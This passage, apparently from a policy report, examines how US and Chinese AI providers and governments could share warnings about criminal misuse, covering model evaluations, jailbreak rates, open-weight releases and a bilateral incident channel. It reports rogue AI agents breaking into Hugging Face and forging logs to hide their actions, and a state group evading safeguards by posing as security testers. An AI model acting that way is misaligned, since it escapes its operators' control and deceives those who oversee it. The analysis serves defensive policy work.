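A match is weak evidence on its own, because many people, criminals included, connect through VPN services, which send thousands of customers' traffic through the same few addresses. Suppose the provider has ten million accounts, the gang controls 12 of them, and one innocent account in 100,000 has also used the reported address. A search would return about 112 accounts, and only 11 percent of them would be the gang's.

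The American provider can narrow the search a great deal by adding that the gang always claims to be testing a client's security. If one in a hundred of the innocent accounts makes the same claim, searching for both traces finds about 13 accounts, 12 of them the gang's. The other probably belongs to a real security tester, so someone still has to check what each account has been doing. A real tester can usually name the client and show a contract.

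The owner of a matching account may also be a victim. The French-speaking hacker who attacked political parties used stolen API keys, so closing the accounts linked to them would have punished the keys' owners. In a case like that, the provider should cancel the key and tell its owner.

### Closing the accounts or watching them

Closing the accounts immediately cuts the gang off from that provider but also alerts the gang. Watching the accounts for a while can reveal whom the gang plans to attack. If the Chinese provider saw the Ohio hospital group's name in the gang's requests on 5 March, it could tell the American provider, which could warn the hospitals ten days before the attack. The gang could not then exploit any weakness the hospitals had fixed, whichever model it used next.

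The drawback is that the provider knowingly serves criminals in the meantime and may misjudge when they are about to attack. The criminals who took over a victim's cloud systems in about three hours would have finished between two daily checks. A reasonable compromise is to block the dangerous requests immediately, watch the accounts for a day or two, and close them at the first sign of a break-in. A provider that cannot watch around the clock should close the accounts immediately.

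### What Chinese law requires

Chinese providers that discover misuse have legal duties that American providers mostly lack. Article 14 of the 2023 Interim Measures requires a provider that finds a user breaking the law to warn the user, limit what the account can do, or suspend or end the service. The provider must also keep the records and report the matter to the authorities. American companies must report child sexual abuse material, but they generally decide for themselves whether to report other crimes.

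Chinese providers probably also know more about their customers. Rules on synthetic media, in force since January 2023, require them to check users' real identities, for example through a mobile phone number, which in China is tied to an identity document. Since September 2025 they have also had to put a hidden label in each AI-generated file to identify the service that made it. If a fraudster in Guangzhou used a Chinese service to make a fake photograph, an American investigator could read the label to find out which company to warn, unless the fraudster had removed the label.

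These duties may do little to stop the gang. The 2023 Measures apply to services for the public in China, and the gang lives elsewhere. A foreign customer may need only an e-mail address and a way to pay to sign up. The provider's monitoring may also miss the attack. The *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, a technical document that supplements the Measures, concentrates on 29 kinds of risky content, and an attack split into small technical tasks might contain none of them. Acting on a warning about the gang could therefore be largely voluntary for a Chinese company, as it is for an American one.

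Article 14 requires a Chinese provider that confirms a warning to report the user, so an American company that sends a warning about a suspect in China is in effect reporting that person to the Chinese authorities. That is the right result for a member of a ransomware gang. But if the traces point to the wrong account, an innocent person may have to answer to the police for someone else's crime.

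### The Chinese industry's safety commitments

Chinese companies have also made voluntary promises. Seventeen, including Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent, DeepSeek and Zhipu, were the first to sign the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) that December. They promised to set up safety teams, have experts attack their models before release to find weaknesses, protect data and infrastructure, tell the public about their models' limits, and do safety research. They also promised "appropriate safety measures" for open-source releases. Moonshot was not among the first signatories.

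Singer (2025) writes in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that the Chinese promises resemble those that mostly Western companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The Seoul companies went further by agreeing to define dangers so serious that they would have to act if a model posed them. But the Chinese promises may carry more weight than their voluntary status suggests. The think tank that announced them belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and Singer notes that earlier pledges by the same alliance led to binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

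In July 2025 members of CnAISDA, a network of Chinese AI safety institutions, launched a new version, the *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025). It added promises to assess how people might misuse advanced AI and to share risk-management experience with other countries. Neither version explains what a company should do when a foreign competitor sends it a warning.

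Outsiders know little about how companies keep these promises. DeepSeek and other signatories published accounts of their own progress in July 2025, and the think tank said it would follow up through further disclosure and testing. The *AI Safety Index* (2025) from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, still found major gaps that December in what DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai) disclosed about risks, and similar gaps at Meta and xAI. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) concluded that even the fuller safety plans of American companies had "weak teeth", partly because some lacked independent audits. Providers in each country therefore have little reason to rely on the other country's commitments, though Chinese providers have slightly more reason than American ones.

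### Finding out whether the other side acted

The simplest evidence that a warning worked is a reply from the recipient with the number of accounts it found and what it did about them. The standard report form could have a space for this. But a company could invent the numbers, and the gang's disappearance from its old servers would prove little, since criminals change servers anyway.

The two providers could agree to test each other. The American provider's staff would open ten accounts with the Chinese provider, imitate a known gang's habits using harmless requests, and report the accounts as if they were real. If the Chinese provider closed nine of them, the American provider could be fairly confident that it acts on warnings. The Chinese provider could run the same test on the American one. The test would not show whether the recipient had also passed the warnings to someone else.

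Published reports help a little. In *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), the Future of Life Institute noted that OpenAI regularly describes the malicious uses it has stopped, but found no published framework for reporting serious incidents. Chinese companies would have as much reason as American ones to ask for proof.

False reports are the opposite problem. A company could falsely report a competitor's best customer as a criminal, hoping that the competitor closes the account. The customer would lose the service in the middle of its work and might well move to the company that sent the report. American and Chinese providers would be quick to suspect this, given their quarrel over distillation. An honest mistake or a forged warning from a criminal seeking revenge would do the same damage.

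The recipient can limit the harm by never closing an account based only on a report. It can start with a restriction that is easy to lift, let customers appeal, and record how often each sender is wrong. It should also tell the sender about mistakes. Unexplained blocking could easily cause the same resentment as it did in the spam talks.

### How Chinese and American models respond to harmful requests

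A warning is more useful if the Chinese model would otherwise help the gang. In September 2025 CAISI, which is part of the standards agency NIST, tested three DeepSeek models against four American models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

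CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) had more mixed results for a newer Chinese model. The testers wrote 30 hacking requests with a plainly criminal purpose and tried them directly and with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 refused most of them either way. The testers also gave it ten longer tasks, with no openly malicious purpose, that required building a working attack on the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. It had up to 300 turns for each task and never refused. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models in the test, but much more often than the American ones.

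The ten longer tasks are closer to what real hackers do. The state-sponsored group that used Claude in 2025 claimed to be testing security and asked for one small job at a time. A single small job gives a model, or the staff who monitor it, little sign of who is asking. Another provider's warning can identify the users as criminals.

These tests reveal less about Chinese providers than about Chinese models. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers with no added filters, but tested the American models with their companies' usual filters. CAISI had also run the DeepSeek models from downloaded weights, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. Testing a downloaded model is a fair way to find out what a criminal could do with a copy, but the gang's accounts in March are on a hosted service, which may have its own filters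 and investigators. CAISI acknowledges that testing the companies' services might give different results, and such tests would be useful to have before deciding which Chinese providers to warn.

### Why closing accounts fails with open-weight models

TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that the model's weights appeared in early November 2026 on Hugging Face, an American website for sharing models. A criminal whom Moonshot banned in December could have downloaded the weights and kept using the same model.

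Running the downloaded model would not have been easy. Moonshot AI's download page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters. The weights of the model's predecessor, Kimi K3, which is the same size, take up 1.4 terabytes, according to Forkast. An Nvidia H200, a chip common in data centres, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill ten. A successful ransomware gang could probably afford that many. A lone fraudster would more likely rent the chips, pay another company that hosts the model, or use a smaller, weaker model.

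Closing accounts therefore still hinders criminals, but it hinders them less as chips get cheaper and small models improve. Developers can do more to prevent misuse before they release a model's weights than afterwards.

### Testing before release

UK AISI and CAISI (2026) tested Kimi K3 together and published their findings on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. The longest test was an attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. It reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

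The simulated network had no defenders, and the testers had turned off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability. Even so, the result was a useful public warning that anyone would soon be able to download a model that could sometimes break into a small, poorly defended company's systems by itself once it had access to the network.

Testing prevents misuse only if the developer is willing to delay or change the model after a bad result. American and Chinese testers could agree to examine open-weight models from each other's countries while the models are available only as hosted services, and developers could promise to wait for the findings before releasing the weights. The weights for Kimi K3.1 Pro came out twelve days after its launch, which is enough time for a short test but not for retraining a model that fails it.

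### Removing hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro itself less dangerous. Its engineers had noticed that the model got better at exploiting software flaws as training went on, although nobody was deliberately training it to hack. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the engineers traced the skill to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in a later stage, where the model learns by trial and error. They removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

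Moonshot then measured the difference on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the program and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control of the program. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores of two other models for comparison.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
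| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro with the hacking data left in | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, another open model | 85.7% |

Removing the data doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent. But this took back only about a sixth of the 57 points that the new training would otherwise have added to the model's score. Maier considers a score of 81 percent high for a model that anyone can download, and that seems right. A gang that fails on one flaw can try another. Someone with enough skill and computing power could also train the model on the missing material.

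Moonshot's stated aim was more limited. It did not want open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reported. By that standard the cut made a difference, because the full version would have beaten DeepSeek's open model on this test and the released version did not. Moonshot also argued that open models help organisations check their own software, including old systems that nobody else examines. But the standard rises with every release, so models can keep getting more dangerous even if each developer stays just behind the strongest one already available.

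Still, rivals could copy this without sharing any secrets. Maier suggests asking other developers to publish the same comparison, with and without the data. American and Chinese companies could agree to do so for every open-weight release, using a common test so that the figures were comparable.

In October 2026 the Chinese government proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting exports of AI tools that find software flaws. The draft was still open for comment when Moonshot announced its model. Wagner and Lindblad (2026), in *AI Safety in China*, do not expect these controls to end open-weight releases.

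### What hosting companies can do

Several kinds of company can still act after a model is released. Hugging Face, for example, could take down the model, or copies altered to remove its safeguards. That would make the files harder to find, but people who had already downloaded them could keep them and post them elsewhere. Taking down a popular model would also hurt its many lawful users, so altered copies are a better target.

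Companies that run open-weight models for paying customers are more useful partners because, like the developer, they have accounts they can check and close. An arrangement that included only developers would leave these companies out. The American provider should send its warning about the gang to any large company that hosts a strong Chinese model, including American companies, which it can warn with far fewer legal difficulties.

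Cloud companies that rent out chips usually cannot see which model a customer is running or what the model is doing, but they know who pays and can cut off a machine that is attacking someone. *AI Safety in China #26* reports that China's AI Industry Alliance, in responding to security problems with the agent program OpenClaw, already sees working through cloud companies as the main way to make AI agents safer. That work is meant to protect users from faulty or hijacked agents, but it gives the alliance contacts at the companies that would have to act against criminals.

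### Where the providers lose the gang

With the warning of 2 March, the Chinese provider might close the gang's accounts on 4 March instead of 5 April. In the original timetable, the gang switched to a downloaded model on the day it lost its accounts, perhaps because it had spent March preparing its machines. After the earlier closure, it would have to do that work at short notice, and the attack on the Ohio hospitals, due on 15 March, might come weeks late or fail. If the provider had first watched the accounts and learned which hospitals were the target, the hospitals would also have had time to prepare.

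The gang could still be back by April. If it rented chips, a cloud company might cut it off after a complaint, and it would have to find another. If the gang runs the model on its own machines, no AI company receives its requests, so none can refuse or record them, or warn anyone about the next victim. The attacks still have to cross the internet, where response teams can block the gang's servers, and the police can still look for its members.

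## Setting up a government channel for AI incidents

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up an incident channel, a direct line for warning each other about serious AI incidents. It could help when an attack is too large or too politically sensitive for companies and response teams to handle alone, for example if criminals' AI agents were locking hospitals' files in both countries at once. But the two governments have published almost nothing about how the line will work, and much of the discussion that led to it was about dangers other than misuse.

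### The talks before September 2026

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to start official talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese objected to American restrictions on AI technology and wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for governing AI. The two governments announced no second round before Biden left office. The talks covered misuse from the beginning, but partly as a complaint about the other government, and rivals are least able to cooperate against misuse that one accuses the other of committing.

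In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was easy to agree to because neither country had announced any plan to give AI that control. The agreement included no way for either side to check that the other was keeping it.

Before President Trump went to Beijing in May 2026, US Treasury officials wanted AI talks that dealt with non-state actors. Neither government's account of the summit explicitly mentioned competition over technology, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. The summit did produce a Board of Trade, but CFR's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* predicted that it would cover farm goods, energy and consumer products and leave AI "outside the room". Fudan University was more hopeful, writing that the meeting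 had helped make discussion of AI more pragmatic. Events over the next four months supported the hopeful view, although the progress came through trade negotiators.

### The Washington summit

On 20 September 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng met in New York for about eight hours of trade talks that also covered AI. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry called this the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultations. A commentator in Phoenix TV's *中美经贸磋商，为元首会晤“暖场”* (2026) said that the Americans had proposed the AI talks and the alert system and were keen to publicise them, while China confirmed only that a dialogue had taken place. The Americans kept their chip export controls off the agenda.

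Trump and Xi met at the White House four days later. Xi said that the two countries could "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", according to the Chinese foreign ministry's account, quoted in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026). Neither leader has come closer to endorsing cooperation against misuse. But the account does not define "misuse" or "abuse", and China's rules for chatbots treat some political speech as misuse.

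Hours before the meeting, Trump had posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that America's guardrail was the Department of Justice. He had also told the UN that the United States would reject any global mechanism to control AI. Neither statement rules out a warning line, because governments can tell each other about criminals without putting new rules on AI companies, and prosecuting those criminals is the Justice Department's job.

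Each government then published its own list of results. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| | White House, 25 September | Chinese State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status of the talks | The two countries "established" them | The two sides agreed on establishing them |
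| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's name for AI in general. Elsewhere the term usually means a system far more capable than any human, which does not exist yet. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both countries had agreed to use the new term, but that the Chinese text does not use it. The difference is harmless as long as everyone knows that "super intelligence" here means AI. An official who took it literally might conclude that a gang using an ordinary chatbot was outside the channel's scope, so the operating rules should define the term.

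The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), which gives them somewhere else to deal with AI in weapons and intelligence. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a reposted Chinese commentary, retells a CNN report that suggests why they might need it. In that report, an American military analyst's chatbot wrongly concluded that a Chinese cargo ship was taking nuclear weapons parts to Iran. American forces were preparing to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the chatbot-assisted report and stopped the operation. The commentary links the story to the AI channel because CNN published it two days before the New York talks, but neither government has made that connection.

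Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said on 28 September that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI worldwide and that China would also keep talking to the United States. He was responding to a question about whether the talks between the two countries were enough (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)).

### What happened in Shenzhen

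Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Beforehand, Bessent said the meeting would advance the new dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. He also described the channel as a direct way of "alerting each other to serious incidents", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Two days before the summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that no public statement explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

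Trump told NBC that he and Xi had agreed it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what that meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This sounds like a broader version of the Lima statement. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how it would work.

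The Chinese account, Xinhua's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), reports that Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against AI risks and keep AI under human control. It uses the ordinary Chinese term for AI in Xi's remarks and "super intelligence" in Trump's. In September the Chinese account had used "AI" for both men's remarks, so Beijing now reports Trump's term without adopting it.

None of these accounts mentions a session of the AI dialogue or says that the incident channel is open. Five days after the summit, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Abiri, Caixin, 2026) still described the next session as due in November. Officials may have met without announcing it, or the two governments may count the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange. Either way, the only concrete result made public concerned the armed forces. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit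 in Miami.

Police cooperation looks further advanced. In Shenzhen, Xi called the two countries' work against telephone and online fraud highly effective and offered to continue it.

### Asking AI companies to "police themselves"

In early September, Reuters reported on the planned agenda for the talks in a story that ran as The Jerusalem Post's *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*. According to the story, Washington wanted to discuss monitoring cyberattacks directed by AI, and had floated a proposal to ask American and Chinese AI companies to "police themselves" and share information to prevent such attacks. Reuters relied on one anonymous source for this, and the Chinese ministries it asked about the talks did not immediately respond. The proposal was the American idea most relevant to misuse, but neither government included it in its list of results.

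If the two governments made such a request, American executives would have political cover for warning Chinese providers, but China's ban on giving data to foreign police without approval would still apply, as would American export controls. A Chinese provider also cannot police itself as an American one can, because the 2023 rules require it to report lawbreaking users to the authorities. According to the same source, Washington wanted to raise the alleged distillation of American models at the talks, so it would have been asking Chinese companies for help while accusing them of copying.

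After Shenzhen, Bessent said that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people are using in cyberattacks was for American companies to keep their technological lead. A lead does help defenders if they use the stronger models to find and fix flaws first. But hackers use American models too, and even with a lead, only the Chinese provider could warn an Ohio hospital that a gang using its service was about to attack. Bessent may see no conflict between racing and sharing warnings, but a Chinese official who heard only the remark about dangerous models could reasonably wonder whether China's warnings were welcome.

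### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 nearly 700 AI agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the American model-sharing website, and forged logs to hide what they had done. The incident gave the September talks much of their urgency, but it was not misuse. OpenAI and security researchers described the agents as rogue, meaning nobody had told them to attack. Reuters also reported that a swarm of OpenAI agents had taken over a German website that spring and used it as a bulletin board for other agents.

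A channel designed for such cases should also cover criminal misuse, because a victim usually can't tell the difference at first. Hugging Face's engineers would have seen stolen access and altered logs whether the culprit was a gang, a spy or a runaway program. If the agents had broken into a Chinese company instead, Beijing would have wanted to know immediately whether the American government was responsible, and OpenAI might have needed days to find out what its agents had been doing. An early message from Washington saying that an American company had lost control of some agents, or that criminals were using an American model, could prevent a serious misunderstanding. Officials often won't know which of these is true when they need to send the message.

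### Earlier lines between rivals

Washington and Moscow set up the original hotline in 1963, after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. It was a teleprinter link rather than the red telephone of legend, because written messages are easier to translate accurately and give leaders time to think. The two sides tested it every hour. Its best-known early use was during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, when Israel attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*. President Johnson used the line to tell the Soviet leadership that American aircraft were heading towards the ship only to investigate. Soviet commanders could otherwise have mistaken the flights for an attack.

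In June 2013 the United States and Russia set up three channels for communicating about cyber incidents. Their response teams would exchange technical information about malware. Officials could send urgent questions through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, offices in Washington and Moscow that had exchanged arms control notices since the 1980s. A secure telephone line connected the White House's cybersecurity coordinator with a senior official of Russia's Security Council.

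The Obama administration used the link through the nuclear centres on 31 October 2016, eight days before the presidential election, to warn Russia against interfering. The message arrived and Russia replied. In December 2019 Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said the two governments had exchanged messages over a closed channel for about a year and that the United States had refused to let Russia publish them. But Russia denied everything, and by October its hackers had already stolen and leaked the Democrats' e-mails. Nobody broke into the vote count, though there is no way to know whether the warning helped prevent this.

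This case is useful mainly for showing how a channel can survive when relations worsen. Russia had annexed Crimea in 2014 and the two governments had stopped most of their regular talks on cybersecurity, but the link survived because it belonged to offices that were staffed around the clock and also handled other business. The case is a poor guide to how a government would respond to a warning about criminals. The Obama administration was asking Russia to admit to an operation by its own intelligence services and stop it, which is much more than a government asks when it warns another about a ransomware gang.

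Many more countries belong to the UN's newer worldwide directory of contact points for cyber incidents, which members agreed to create in 2023 and which opened in May 2024. Each participating government names a diplomat and a technical expert whom others can reach in an emergency, and more than a hundred have done so. The UN sends test messages to check that the contacts still answer. Governments have said very little about using the directory in real attacks, so the public evidence is mostly about tests. The directory still gives the United States and China an easy place to start, since each could add an AI specialist to its contacts without negotiating anything new.

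### What should trigger an alert

Huxiu names the threshold as the main point of disagreement. The United States spoke of serious threats to national security, and China did not want one government to decide alone what counted as one. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, lists what the negotiators have to settle: which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if a country fails to report. A person involved in the Chinese negotiations told Yuyuan Tantian that time had been short in September, so the two countries would leave the specifics for November.

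A low threshold for alerts would make the important warnings hard to spot. According to Huxiu, the British organisation CLTR recorded 306 cases of AI systems out of control in July 2026. If each had triggered an alert, officials would have received about ten a day, plus any alerts about misuse. But if only a "threat to national security" triggered an alert, a gang could attack hospitals for weeks before anyone used the channel.

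It would be easier to agree on examples than on a definition. The examples in this table are invented.

| Event | Use the government line? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A provider bans a ransomware gang | No | Other providers need the warning and can act on it faster |
| The gang's AI agents lock files at hospitals in several cities | Yes | Patients are in danger and the other country's hospitals may be next |
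| A company's agents escape its control and break into foreign networks | Yes | The other government could take it for a deliberate attack |
| A provider finds a prompt that gets several models to explain how to make a biological weapon | Yes, but without the prompt | Developers in both countries need to look for the weakness |
| One government's hackers break into the other's ministries | No | Neither government will report its own spies |
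| A chatbot gives one country's navy false information about the other's ships | No, use a military line | Officers need to talk to each other directly |

The rules should also cover who sends the alert. According to EconoTimes, Bessent said either side should be able to give prompt warning of serious incidents involving its own models. That suits hosted models but not open-weight ones. If the gang attacked American hospitals with a downloaded Chinese model, Beijing would have nothing to report, and the Americans would learn of the attack from the victims. So the victims' country should also be able to send an alert, whoever made the model.

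### Who answers and how they know a message is real

Bessent and He led the talks, but a finance ministry is an odd place for an emergency line. By late September China had not said which office would answer on its side, according to Huxiu. The office on each side needs staff at all hours who can read the other side's language and know whom to call next. The US State Department's nuclear centre already has officers on duty around the clock. In China, the national response team, CNCERT, knows the domestic companies and has worked with foreigners on technical problems. An office that already handles routine messages is better than a new one used only in a crisis, because its staff notice quickly when something is broken.

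Whichever office China chooses, other Chinese agencies may read the messages, so the Americans should leave out unfixed software flaws.

Authentication is harder than it was in 1963, because anyone can now imitate a voice. In 2025 someone used AI to pose as Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, and contacted three foreign ministers. A criminal posing as an American duty officer could do great damage by telling Beijing that an American model was attacking Chinese power stations. The two offices should exchange encryption keys in person beforehand and reject any alert without a valid digital signature. If someone telephones, the officer who answers can hang up and call back on a number that both sides have already tested. A correctly signed alert can still be mistaken, so each one should state how confident the sender is and what evidence the sender has.

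### Whether the other side must reply

The two governments could agree that whichever one receives an alert must confirm within an hour that a person has read it. Confirming does not commit the recipient to any further action, and if no confirmation arrives, the sender knows to try another route. A promise to investigate or help is much harder to obtain, because the recipient may suspect that its own agencies are involved. It might refuse to join a channel that obliged it to find out and report back.

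Chan of Brookings raises the possibility of a coordinated response, which could mean cutting off a gang's servers in both countries in the same hour. That would be valuable, but alerts with a confirmation are a more realistic start because neither side has to reveal its plans. If a few alerts prove accurate and useful, officials will have a better case for acting together.

Yuyuan Tantian wants consequences for a government that does not report incidents, but workable ones are hard to identify. Neither country could punish the other without risking the whole arrangement, and each would discover most failures to report only by spying. The more practical penalty is that a government that conceals incidents will receive fewer warnings itself.

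### How companies would feed in

The government would seldom be the first to learn of an incident. OpenAI could examine what its agents had done to Hugging Face, and providers usually notice a gang's accounts before the police do. Each large provider therefore needs a named contact at its own government's office and a short reporting form. The government also has to pass information back to providers. An alert from Beijing is of little use if it stays at the State Department while an American cloud company keeps renting machines to the attackers.

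Companies have good reasons to hesitate before reporting AI incidents. If a provider tells the US government about an embarrassing failure, the government may pass the information to the Chinese government, and Chinese competitors may know about it a day later. The US government could reduce this fear by promising to show the company any alert before sending it, except when lives are in immediate danger, and to leave out the company's name where it can. A smaller company that has never dealt with a national security agency may still wait to see whether the problem goes away.

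Companies could police misuse themselves by warning each other about banned users every week, and use the government line only when an incident became an emergency. If officials insisted on handling every warning, the line would be overloaded and slow.

### Whether anyone would pick up

American officials have often found that China does not answer in a crisis. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American spy plane, which made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan. The American ambassador spent hours trying to reach someone in authority. In 2021 Kurt Campbell, then Biden's chief adviser on Asia, complained that when Washington used its hotlines to China, they rang for hours in an empty room. In February 2023 the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country, and the American defence secretary asked for a call with China's defence minister.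 China declined, and said afterwards that the Americans had not created the right atmosphere.

These were probably not technical failures. Chinese officials often cannot speak until the leadership has settled on a position, and some Chinese strategists think that a reliable crisis line encourages American forces to take more risks near China. Silence can also signal anger. The same could happen in an AI crisis, especially if one government suspected the other of causing it.

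Regular contact before a crisis is a partial remedy, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, suggest in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (2026). A duty officer who exchanges a test message with a counterpart every week and compares notes on small incidents every few months is more likely to get an answer in a crisis. The hourly tests on the Moscow hotline and the routine notices between the nuclear centres served the same purpose. But routine contact between duty officers cannot keep a channel working if a leader has decided not to talk.

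The record is also less discouraging for misuse than for military crises. In 2001 and 2023 the Americans wanted to talk about something one of the two governments had done, but a warning about criminals can be useful even if nobody replies. Suppose Washington had sent one on 16 March 2027, the day after the invented gang locked the Ohio hospital group's files, listing the gang's server addresses and describing its method. CNCERT could have passed these details to Chinese companies without replying to the Americans, eight days before the gang reached the manufacturer in Zhejiang. However, an attack on one hospital group might not meet the threshold for an alert, which is a good reason to base the threshold on the danger to patients rather than the effect on national security.

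Abiri objects that incident alerts help only after something has gone wrong, and argues that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Bessent's plan to exchange testing practices would be a step toward that, if Trump's dislike of regulation doesn't block it. The plan matters more than the alert channel for open-weight models, because they can't be recalled after release.

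## Cooperating without a direct agreement

A private warning from an American provider to a Chinese one requires some trust between the companies and permission from both governments. Companies can get part of the benefit with less trust and less permission. They can publish what they learn about misuse, adopt similar limits on dangerous help without talking to each other, or send information to a third party that both sides accept.

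### What American companies publish

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google regularly publish reports on people who misuse AI, and Chinese companies can read them freely. American export controls generally do not cover published information, so a company that would need a licence to e-mail a technical description to Zhipu can usually publish it on its website.

Anthropic's September 2026 report includes indicators for several cases. For a studio whose dating apps used Claude to run invented personas, it lists web domains, a server address, two app identifiers and ten brand names. A Chinese provider could quickly search its own records for these. It would have good reason to, since the studio was based in China and used several companies' models. Claude held the conversations, another model made the profile pictures, and a third suggested replies for the real people whom the studio hired to make video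 calls.

OpenAI's February 2026 report is more useful for recognising how a fraud works. The gang behind the Indonesian dating scam advertised to men who liked golf, yachts and fine dining, then charged them for a series of "missions". It also used ChatGPT to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers, and to write daily reports estimating how much the gang could take from each victim in a final payment, which they called the "kill". Supervisors like these could easily use a Chinese model instead. Their paperwork would reveal the fraud sooner than their flirtatious messages, which look much like anyone else's.

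Google's reports also cover attacks in which criminals used other companies' models. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes criminals who planned a mass attack using a previously unknown flaw in a popular tool for managing computer systems. The flaw let someone with a stolen password skip the second login check. Google doesn't think the criminals used its model, Gemini, but the attack code looked machine-written because it was full of tutorial-style explanations and included an invented severity score. Google told the tool's maker about the flaw, and this may have prevented the attack.

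The same report names programs that pool accounts at several AI companies, which can hide one user's activity among many others'. A provider can look for these programs' network traffic. Google also labels the attackers' methods with codes from public catalogues kept by MITRE, an American non-profit. A Chinese analyst can look up the code T1566 and see that it means phishing, so nobody has to negotiate a common vocabulary.

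Providers can also use the reports to decide which accounts to examine first. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on hacking. It concluded that the most dangerous users now stood out by how they organised AI agents to work together rather than by their technical skill.

### Slow reports and unwanted readers

These reports come too late to stop most of the people they describe. Anthropic observed the dating apps' conversations in April and published the case in September. Google Threat Intelligence Group released its latest edition on 16 November 2026, ten weeks after the previous one, and earlier gaps were longer. The invented gang used the Chinese provider for less than five weeks. To help stop it, the American provider would have to publish the gang's server addresses within days and the full account later.

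Criminals also read the reports, so a gang that finds its server on a public list will move to another one. File fingerprints may stop being useful even faster if AI agents keep rebuilding the malware, as the Russian espionage group's agents did. A description of the gang's method stays useful for longer, but publishing it also teaches the method to more people.

Companies already limit this drawback by publishing only part of what they know. In its biology cases, Anthropic withheld the names of the laboratories and certain techniques, and it told Apple and Google how the dating apps got past app-store review. A sensible rule would be to publish what the attackers already know about themselves and withhold how the provider caught them.

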